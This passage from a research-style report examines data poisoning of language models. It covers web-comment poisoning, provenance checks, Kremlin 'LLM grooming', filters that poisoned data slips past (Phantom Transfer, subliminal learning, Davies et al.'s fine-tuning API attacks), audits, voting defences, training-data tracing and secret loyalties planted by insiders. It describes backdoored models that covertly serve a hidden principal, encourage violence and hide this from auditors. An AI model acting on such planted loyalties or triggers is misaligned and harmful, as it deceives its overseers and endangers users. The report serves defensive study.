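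The researchers therefore used claims of this kind in their training experiment. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company in each of three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, before and after clean instruction tuning, the post-training stage that teaches models to answer requests.

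| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The larger models were more sensitive to the smallest dose before tuning, but kept very little of the effect at any dose afterward. The test used only 20 unseen comparisons for each pair of companies, so the last two rows may show little more than chance. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels, which make planted text easier to spot, the effect in the largest tuned model disappeared (−0.3 points at the 0.1% dose).

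The smallest dose is also large by the standards of comment spam. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 surviving comments. Graf and colleagues show convincingly that a stranger's comment can get through a modern curation pipeline, but the evidence that such comments would change a finished chatbot's opinions is weak.

### What each check proves

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. Developers can check parts of that record in several ways, each limited to a narrow question.

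| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has not changed since someone computed the hash | Whether it was already malicious |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Whether that person examined it |
| Identified publisher | Which site served the page | Who wrote each part of it |
| Training-data proof | The trainer used the declared data | Whether the declared data is harmless |

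A malicious comment under a newspaper article could pass all four checks. The hash would match, the newspaper could sign the page, the address would be genuine, and the proof would correctly record that the model had trained on the comment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) makes the same point about hashes and signatures in supply-chain guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026. These methods verify data only against its source and do not detect anything that happened before publication.

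Graf and colleagues suggest tracing authorship within the page. Extraction software could strip out comments or filter them separately, and developers could give less weight to pages with open comment forms. They could also compare successive crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. These measures depend on software that can distinguish comments from articles. Developers would also lose useful text, since people answer many practical questions in comments and forums.

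Training-data proofs instead guard against dishonesty by the trainer. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how hashes can prevent someone from training on one dataset and later claiming to have used another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a trainer convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of the paper's checks relies on models briefly performing unusually well on examples they have just seen.

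That check can confirm that the declared examples were in the training data. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that it is poor at ruling out undeclared examples, which include anything a poisoner adds. Their system keeps a signed log of the whole training run. Each time training adjusts the model, the software records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after. It then repeats a random sample of the steps to confirm that the declared data and method lead from one fingerprint to the next.

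If the trainer has falsified *k* steps and the software repeats a share *p* of all steps, the chance that it misses every false one is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When it repeats 1% of steps, it misses a single false step 99% of the time, but it misses all of 250 false steps only about 8% of the time. The fingerprints add protection because they make it hard to alter the model without changing many parameters or leaving a visible break in the log.

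Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest test, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Earlier cryptographic proofs were too slow for models of this size. However, the practical version runs partly on the trainer's machines and assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the program that signs the log. The full check also requires the training data. If a developer publishes only the weights, outsiders can confirm little more than that particular texts, such as test questions, were absent from training.

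Such a log could reveal an employee adding documents after the filters have run, but not a poisoned web page in the declared crawl, because the trainer did use that page as declared. If someone later finds a poisoned page, the log can show which models trained on it.

### The price of using only vetted sources

A developer could instead refuse data from strangers. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open datasets. Its share of Dolma 3's tokens is smaller, because documents from other sources are longer and the developers chose the final proportions. Without Common Crawl, Dolma 3 would still shrink to about 1.4 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of its size. More than half of the remainder would be scientific PDFs, which also have many authors.

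Strict vetting would also change whose writing the model learns from. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that careless filtering tends to erase the experiences of marginalised people. Reputable sources can also be open to attackers, as the attack on Wikipedia shows.

Official guidance doesn't resolve this. In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partners tell organisations to prefer authoritative sources, log every change to their data in a signed record that nobody can rewrite, and check hashes on download. They also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their training data contains no known compromised material. These measures are practical for a company's own records or a few thousand fine-tuning examples, where someone can be responsible for each file. But a supplier can certify only what it knows, and suppliers of web-scale data know very little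 about individual pages.

The agencies agree with Carlini and colleagues that web crawls offer no such safeguards. They call filtering out malicious data a best-effort task and say they can't yet prescribe exact methods for it. They advise organisations that lack the resources to vet a crawl to avoid using one until someone builds a system for establishing trust. Few developers of large language models could avoid web crawls and still have enough text.

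The agencies also suggest relying on consensus, as do Carlini and colleagues, by accepting a piece of data only if it appears on many different sites. This makes poisoning the data harder for an attacker with one or two domains, but it could backfire against an attacker who runs 150.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, is already about that size. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites draw on Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce nothing original. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, found the sites so unpleasant to use that it suspected they were meant for machines rather than people. In early 2025 it proposed the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories online to manipulate the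 output of language models.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* adds that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and presents the result as a case of propaganda entering training data. But a chatbot's answer doesn't show whether a claim came from its training data. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so a model that never trained on a Pravda article can still find one and repeat it.

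Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer a rival explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have written little or nothing, so a search turns up whatever exists. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). The researchers found little evidence of grooming and concluded that such references reflect gaps in the available information. The study was small, and the choice of questions may explain much of the difference between 5% and a third.

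Two later studies support the idea that a question's subject and language matter a great deal. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used topics with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the Kremlin-aligned version of contested claims about these topics in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. These rates describe the worst case, not how chatbots behave on ordinary questions.

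In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected a much larger sample of 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. Citing such a source is less serious than repeating a falsehood from it.

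There is good evidence that someone intends to influence the models. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under US, British and EU sanctions. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, and for monthly edits intended partly to "train" six AI platforms. An Atlantic Council researcher quoted in the article thinks the firm tries to reach chatbots indirectly by flooding search engines. It is harder to show that such efforts succeed. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots named Pravda as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, although the Pravda network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

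Most of this evidence points to retrieval, but it doesn't rule out an effect through training. A data void would also make it easier to influence a model through training, because planted claims would compete with little clean text on the same subject. Graf and colleagues expect attacks to be easier in languages with less text online for a similar reason.

The two routes, retrieval and training, need different remedies. For retrieval, a company can stop its chatbot from using a site as soon as someone identifies it, and GDI proposes a regularly updated list for this purpose. But the list would always be behind. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes NewsGuard's warning that the network keeps adding domains and that the same stories remain available from the outlets it copies. If a claim has entered the model through training, blocking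 the site does not remove it. Researchers could look for such claims by asking the same questions with web search switched off, then searching the training data for the network's articles. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer can search the training data.

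## Can poisoned examples be filtered out before training?

A developer who can't establish who wrote a document can still examine its contents. Curation pipelines already screen documents for quality, so they could also check for poisoned examples, which would catch an attack before the developer pays for training.

### How the filters work

The simplest filters compare how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted reference set, then remove every example containing a word that is unusually common in the suspect data. These filters easily find triggers made of rare characters.

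Other filters look for outliers. They turn each example into a list of numbers, either by using a separate model that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers or by recording the internal activity of the model being trained. Poisoned examples that serve the same purpose may form their own cluster or lie far from the rest.

A language model can also judge whether each example looks malicious. It responds to meaning as well as to odd words, but it needs some guidance on what to look for.

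Paraphrasing doesn't require identifying the poisoned examples. Another model rewrites every example, which is meant to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. In Graf and colleagues' test, however, most fluent claims survived the rewriting.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

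- Poisoned documents missed: 250 × 0.05 ≈ 12
- Clean documents flagged: 100 million × 0.01 ≈ 1 million
- Share of flagged documents that are poisoned: 238 in about 1,000,000, or 1 in 4,200
- Time to review the flagged documents at a minute each: about 16,700 hours

That is roughly nine years of full-time work for one person. The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags, losing only 1% of the data. The 12 remaining poisoned documents are far fewer than the 100 with which the same attack failed. However, a filter that looks for unusual text will remove a disproportionate share of writing in rare dialects and on specialist subjects.

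An attacker who expects the filter can insert 5,000 documents so that 250 survive. This multiplies their work by 20, which is a serious obstacle for someone who writes each page by hand but a small one for someone who posts with software.

Recall also won't stay at 95%, because an attacker who has a copy of the filter can test drafts against it and plant only those that pass. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes its own filter, describes how attackers have repeatedly adapted to detectors. Once a detector treats a feature as a sign of poison, attackers add a constraint that suppresses the feature but keeps the effect on training.

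Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to review what a filter flags, but this only helps if the filter flags the poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. The poisoned examples looked like normal questions and answers and contained nothing harmful. The researchers tried three outlier detectors in several configurations, as well as a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best one had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1 (F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned), and it missed more than half of the poisoned examples.

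The best evidence in favour of filtering comes from *GradSentry* (2026), a filter that examines how each example would change a model's parameters. In tests on three question-answering datasets, it caught every poisoned example, even against adaptive attackers. The trigger worked in 66% to nearly 100% of cases without the filter and in none with it. On one dataset, the F1 score was only about 0.72 because more than four in ten of the flagged examples were clean, but a developer with data to spare can accept losing them.

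These attacks all tied a trigger to a fixed output, so the poisoned examples affected the model in similar ways. Poisoned examples from an attack without a fixed output might not show this similarity. The method also requires running every example through a model, which is practical for a few thousand examples but takes a lot of compute for 100 million documents.

### The limit on checking examples one at a time

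Some attacks can't be detected in any single training example. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. The attacker is a customer who wants answers the company forbids. The company screens each uploaded example and, later, each of the model's replies. The researchers call these checks pointwise because they consider one item at a time.

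Their argument starts from the fact that a model can word most replies in several acceptable ways, and a filter that allows ordinary use has to allow all of them. If the attacker chooses between these wordings according to a hidden rule, the model learns the rule from the dataset as a whole, and its choice of wording can then encode a forbidden answer. Each example is still something the model might have written for an honest customer. A better filter that checks examples one at a time wouldn't help, because the rule exists only in the relation between examples.

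The researchers tested two attacks of this kind on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After either attack, the model correctly answered 98.4% of new multiple-choice questions on a forbidden subject. When the researchers added their own monitors, which blocked replies that broke OpenAI's rules or merely looked suspicious, the scores fell only to 96.7% and 82.0%. The scores for two older attacks that hid their content in codes fell to 16.4% and 34.4%, because the coded text itself looked strange.

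The argument doesn't apply to filters that compare examples with one another. Such comparisons may be practical for a fine-tuning set, but Davies and colleagues consider it intractable to examine sizeable groups of pretraining documents together. Even comparing 100 million documents two at a time would involve about 5 quadrillion pairs. The researchers also warn that searching for harm that is spread across many innocent-looking items tends to raise false alarms.

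### Subliminal learning

In Davies and colleagues' attacks, the attacker chooses the rule. But Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can leave a signal in data without anyone designing a code.

In the experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They delete any output that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on what remains, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

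*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student can predict those numbers better if its own activity shifts in the same direction, so training produces that shift. Part of the direction is specific to one model, which would explain why the effect transfers poorly between models.

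The signal can also pass through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) took a teacher model that had a strong preference for a certain animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference also rose when the text described the animal as unpleasant. Developers who paraphrase their data for safety therefore need to trust the model that does the paraphrasing.

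There are good reasons to doubt that attackers could rely on subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only to 12.9% when there was no system prompt.

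### An attack that survives the filters

*Phantom Transfer*, by Andrew Draganov and three colleagues, adapts subliminal learning into an attack on ordinary chatbot training. The hypothetical victim is an AI laboratory that fine-tunes a model on about 52,000 everyday requests with short answers. A teacher model writes the answers after being instructed to favour a target, which in the main experiments was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The attacker then deletes every example that mentions the target or shows detectable warmth towards it. The remaining examples, which include temperature conversions, dictionary definitions and grammar exercises, seem to teach only brevity.

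The researchers trained four student models on such data and asked each one about its favourites in 50 ways. Across 32 training runs, the students named the target in 51% of answers on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. The teacher and student didn't have to be related, since answers written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The researchers count eleven defences, one of which is a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random. They ran two versions each of the word-frequency filter and the language-model judge. In the basic version, the defender knew nothing about the attack. In the "oracle" version, the word filter could compare the data with a clean copy of the same dataset, and the judge received a description of the attack and its target.

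No version of either filter caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so many of the apparent catches may be false alarms. The informed judge mostly picked examples with some link to the target, such as a party checklist that included "bin liners", a British term. Removing these examples made little difference, as the table shows. Each figure in the table is an average over 16 training runs, one for each combination of student and target.

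| Defence | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, basic | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 52.8% |
| Judge, basic | 53.3% |
| Judge, oracle | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 35.9% |

Paraphrasing helped most, but it left a strong preference in place. Many of the answers were only a few words long, so the paraphrasing model had little to change.

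The researchers tested the other five defences on one student model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them looked for outliers, and with these the target appeared in 50% to 63% of answers on average, compared with 60% for the control. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled poison for the same four targets, which no real defender would have. It stopped the attack completely for Stalin, but the other three targets still appeared in 34% to 56% of answers.

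The classifier sorted examples into five classes and was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for picking out individual poisoned examples. But even a weak signal adds up over thousands of examples, so a defender might be able to tell that a dataset is poisoned without knowing which examples to remove. The study did not test this.

The same types of filter worked well against other attacks:

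| Attack | Caught by word frequency | Caught by judge | Defender's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an invented word as the trigger | 100% | 100% | None |
| Facts about Hitler that give a model his persona | 100% | 100% | Full |
| Backdoor hidden in data about Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% | Full |
| The two attacks of Davies and colleagues, rebuilt with harmless questions | Not tested | 100% | Full, including the code |
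| *Phantom Transfer*, four targets | 4.1–5.4% | 0.1–5.8% | None or full |

The judge's success against the attacks of Davies and colleagues doesn't refute their argument, because the judge had the hidden rule in advance. The clean examples were also plain multiple-choice questions in a different format from the poisoned ones, which made the two easy to tell apart.

Draganov's team also built a backdoored version, in which the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned a certain US president. They poisoned half of its 50,000 training examples. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the behaviour.

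### What audits of the poisoned models found

If filters miss the poisoned examples, the developer can still examine the trained model. One test used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model being examined and another scores the conversation. On a scale of 0 to 10 for whether a model needs attention, the models with a hidden preference for Reagan scored 6.2 to 7.8 under the standard instructions, and a clean model scored 6.4.

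Asking the models about their loyalties and favourite things worked better. A judge model concluded that something was wrong with the Reagan models in every evaluation, but it also concluded this about the clean model in 30% of evaluations. It was much worse at identifying what was wrong. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for one model, 30% for another and none for the other two.

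Direct questions were much less useful against the backdoor. They raised suspicion in 0% to 80% of evaluations, depending on the model, compared with 10% for a clean model, and the judge never identified a backdoor. The researchers also tried writing the first words of a reply and letting the model finish it, which is possible only with open-weight models. This method gave mixed results for the plain preference and found the backdoor in only 10% of evaluations of one model.

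None of these audits looked inside the models. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) looked inside student models from ordinary subliminal learning and could identify the hidden trait of nearly every one from its weights.

Scores on an ordinary benchmark might also have raised suspicion. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 70% after training on Gemma 3's clean answers and 50% to 64% after training on its poisoned ones. GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell further, from 56% to between 23% and 36%. The drop was smaller, and sometimes absent, when GPT-4.1 wrote the poisoned answers.

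### How far the attack reaches

Most of the datasets in *Phantom Transfer* contained only poisoned examples. Since the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data, an attacker who gets a few hundred pages into a web crawl could not expect it to work. The attack is mainly a danger to developers who take a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier or train on another model's output. Unlike developers of web-scale models, they can protect themselves by asking who produced the data. They can also dilute it with clean examples, if they have enough that they trust.

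The goal was also modest. In nearly all the experiments, the attacker wanted only to shift the model's sentiment. In one extra test, a poisoned model claimed to be conscious in 56% of its answers, compared with 16% after clean training, but the researchers did not try to plant insecure code or harmful commands. The attack is also unreliable for any given target. When the researchers tried 30 public figures, the largest student model's mentions of the target rose by ten points or more for only 11.

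Nief and colleagues' objection to subliminal learning may apply here too, because Draganov's team trained their open-weight students with LoRA and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It is unknown whether the attack still works when a developer trains all of a model's parameters.

### Models that vote

Every filter so far depends on a guess about what poison looks like. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid the guess by limiting how much damage any one example can do. Their method works as follows:

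1. A hash of each training example assigns it to one of many slices. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding poison doesn't move the clean examples.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each slice.
3. All the models vote on every answer, and the most popular answer wins.

A poisoned example lands in one slice and can corrupt only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the attacker inserts *p* examples, the result is safe whenever

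V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2p + 1

where V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. To tolerate 250 poisoned examples, the winner needs a lead of 501 votes, so there must be at least 501 models even if they all agree. If only 90% of them choose the winner and the rest choose the runner-up, the developer needs about 630. At 75% agreement, the number is about 1,000.

The guarantee does not depend on how the poison works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

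The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images) and on photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images). The last column gives the number of inserted or deleted examples that the vote can withstand while classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

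| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn to recognize digits from 20 to 50 examples. Photographs are harder, so adding models eventually reduces both accuracy and the strength of the guarantee. Models trained on too few photographs disagree more, which shrinks the winning label's lead in the vote.

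A large language model needs far more data than either. If a developer split Dolma 3 into 501 slices, each would hold about 12 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 600 million parameters, whereas the larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion. Training each of the 501 models on as much text as the whole of Dolma 3 would take nearly 3,000 trillion tokens and multiply the cost of training by 501. Together the models would have 16 trillion parameters, and all 501 would have to run for each token of a reply. An attacker could respond by planting 5,000 documents, and the developer would then need more than 10,000 models.

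The method is more practical for fine-tuning. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends it to models that write text. The models have to vote on each token in turn, because changing one word affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system call a different tool.

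The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 seconds on one graphics processor. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay, but the developer would have to pay for the extra hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

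Voting can also make attacks less successful when there are too many poisoned examples for it to guarantee an answer. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset and used 20 models, which can guarantee an answer against at most nine poisoned examples. In the case where a single model did worst, the vote still cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Twenty small adapters on a shared model take much less compute than 500, so a developer might reasonably use them even without a guarantee.

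However, all the copies start from the same pretrained model. If its pretraining data contained a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and they might all vote for the attacker's answer. The guarantee covers only the data that the developer split into slices.

Better engineering may not remove the trade-off between safety and accuracy. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, no method trained on *N* examples can tolerate much more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If that is right, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. It would also mean that a skill a model can learn from 100 examples is easy to protect, while one that takes most of the web to learn can have almost no guarantee against poisoning.

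## Does an open training pipeline help attackers or defenders?

If a developer published its filter against poisoned data, attackers could test their poisoned data against it, but outside researchers could also measure how much the filter misses. Arguments about openness are often confused because the word covers five different things, each with its own benefits and drawbacks.

| What is open | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
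|---|---|---|
| Contribution: anyone can add data | A way in that requires no break-in | More data, from more kinds of people |
| The dataset | A list of sources to target | A chance to search for poison and trace bad outputs |
| The filters and training recipe | A copy to rehearse against | Measurements of what gets through |
| The weights | Private testing, and a model to alter | Access to the model's internal activity |
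| The repository: anyone can upload models | An audience for altered copies | Files that any security researcher can scan |

Ai2 publishes the data, filters, recipe and weights of Olmo 3, while most developers of open-weight models release only the weights. But an outsider can poison pretraining data even if a company keeps its whole pipeline secret, because any company that trains on a web crawl takes text from strangers.

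### Does hiding the recipe help?

Keeping the data mix, filters and training settings secret forces an attacker to guess, but a guess may be enough. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the training recipe, and their backdoor still reached the finished agent. Secrecy can make an attack take more work, because the number of poisoned examples needed depends on settings such as the learning rate, but an attacker who doesn't know the settings can plant extra examples to be safe.

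Publishing a dataset can do more harm, because it may show attackers exactly which sources to tamper with. Carlini and colleagues knew which expired domains to buy because the image datasets were public lists of web addresses. Hashes can address this weakness, and a random copying order can address the predictable copying of Wikipedia. Neither remedy requires secrecy. Hiding the list of sources also conceals less than it seems to, since an attacker can guess that a large language model probably trained on Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

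Published filters let an attacker test text against them before planting it. Testing against the Olmo filters did not significantly help Graf and colleagues' planted comments, but it would probably help a site owner more, because a site owner can change the whole page.

The same published filters let Graf and colleagues estimate how many planted comments survive curation, which outsiders can't do for a developer whose filters are secret. Other experiments depended on published models. For example, Souly and colleagues started their language-switching test from a Pythia checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

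Secrecy makes the most sense for a detector built specifically to catch poison. Quality filters remove pages for reasons mostly unrelated to attacks, so an attacker would learn less from their rules than from a poison detector's. Hiding the quality filters and the training recipe seems to hinder researchers much more than attackers, so a developer could publish both and show the detector's settings only to selected researchers.

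### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Published data also lets people investigate after something has gone wrong. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a model's answer with everything the model trained on. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long stretches with rare words.
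3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance to the conversation.

The tool is fast because it keeps an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, it searched 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, it averaged 4.5 seconds per answer on one server without graphics processors.

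Such a tool could help against Hu and colleagues' backdoored agent. The poisoned documents contain the attacker's command, so once someone catches the agent writing that command, searching the training data for it should turn up the documents. The developer could then delete every document with the same text and look for whoever published it. If the dataset is closed, only the developer can run this search.

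OLMoTrace can't help until someone has seen the model misbehave, so it won't find a trigger that nobody has set off. It also finds only verbatim matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name broke a match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival tool did. It would be no use against the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, whose poisoned examples never mention the target. If that attack made a model praise Catholicism, a search based on the praise would turn up harmless pages about Catholicism instead of the poisoned examples.

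Liu and colleagues warn that even an exact match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. Some methods estimate the influence of each training example, but they take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.

### What a closed pipeline leaves unchecked

A developer could buy or write all its data and run the model only on its own servers. This would shut out web commenters and people who upload altered copies, but not employees, contractors or executives. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares possible attackers. It lists public datasets as the access route for terrorist groups, which have limited money and expertise. Insiders have direct access to the training data and infrastructure, and states can recruit insiders. Closing the pipeline therefore works best against weaker attackers.

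An insider could also try to give a model a secret loyalty, which can be more ambitious than a backdoor with one fixed response. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes models that advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without anyone telling the operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. The paper's online summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, distinguishes narrow loyalties, such as inserting one particular security flaw in response to a password, from broad ones, where the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides for itself how to serve the principal.

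Researchers have built only narrow versions. The closest example in a public product is Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a deployed model can give one person's opinions special weight without any announcement, though it doesn't show that anyone planted a loyalty.

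Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family, by fine-tuning them on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage a user to take extreme action, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the action would benefit that politician. In many of the conversations, the model refused because the user lacked such views or because the action would benefit someone else. These examples taught the models to hide the behaviour in other situations.

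In new conversations that met the conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time, compared with at most 1% in conversations about a different politician. Auditors who could only query the models tried five standard techniques and detected nothing unless they knew the politician's name. Even with the name, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

Reading the training data worked better. The researchers diluted the poison with ordinary conversations, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random examples from each mixture for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three examples with the highest rating was. One confirmed example is enough to start an investigation, so an outside auditor who can see the training data has an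 advantage over one who can only question the model.

That advantage depends on how much of the data is poisoned and how obvious the poison is. These examples openly encouraged violence, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler data could evade the check. Random sampling would also rarely catch a small attack on pretraining. If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, only about 1 in 4,000 random samples of 100 documents would include a poisoned one.

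In the experiment, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and response needed fewer than 900 examples to work every time, whereas the loyalty, trained with the same method, needed the full set of about 60,000. Someone who posts comments would probably struggle to get that much coordinated material into a fine-tuning set, but a data supplier or an employee with write access could add it all at once.

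*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers apply strict access rules to everyone, including executives. IAPS's *AI Integrity* calls for access controls, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and programmes to detect insider threats. These measures can stop a dishonest employee, but they are much weaker against an attack by the company's leaders, who can change the rules and choose who reads the logs. An attacker inside the company could also corrupt the software that monitors the model. The agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

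The best argument for openness is that outsiders can check published data without relying on the developer's staff. But a dishonest developer could publish a cleaned-up dataset, and outsiders would need a training log like Liu and Sharma's to notice. The danger also depends on how capable the model is. IAPS judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but expected this could change soon.

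### Published models that nobody checks

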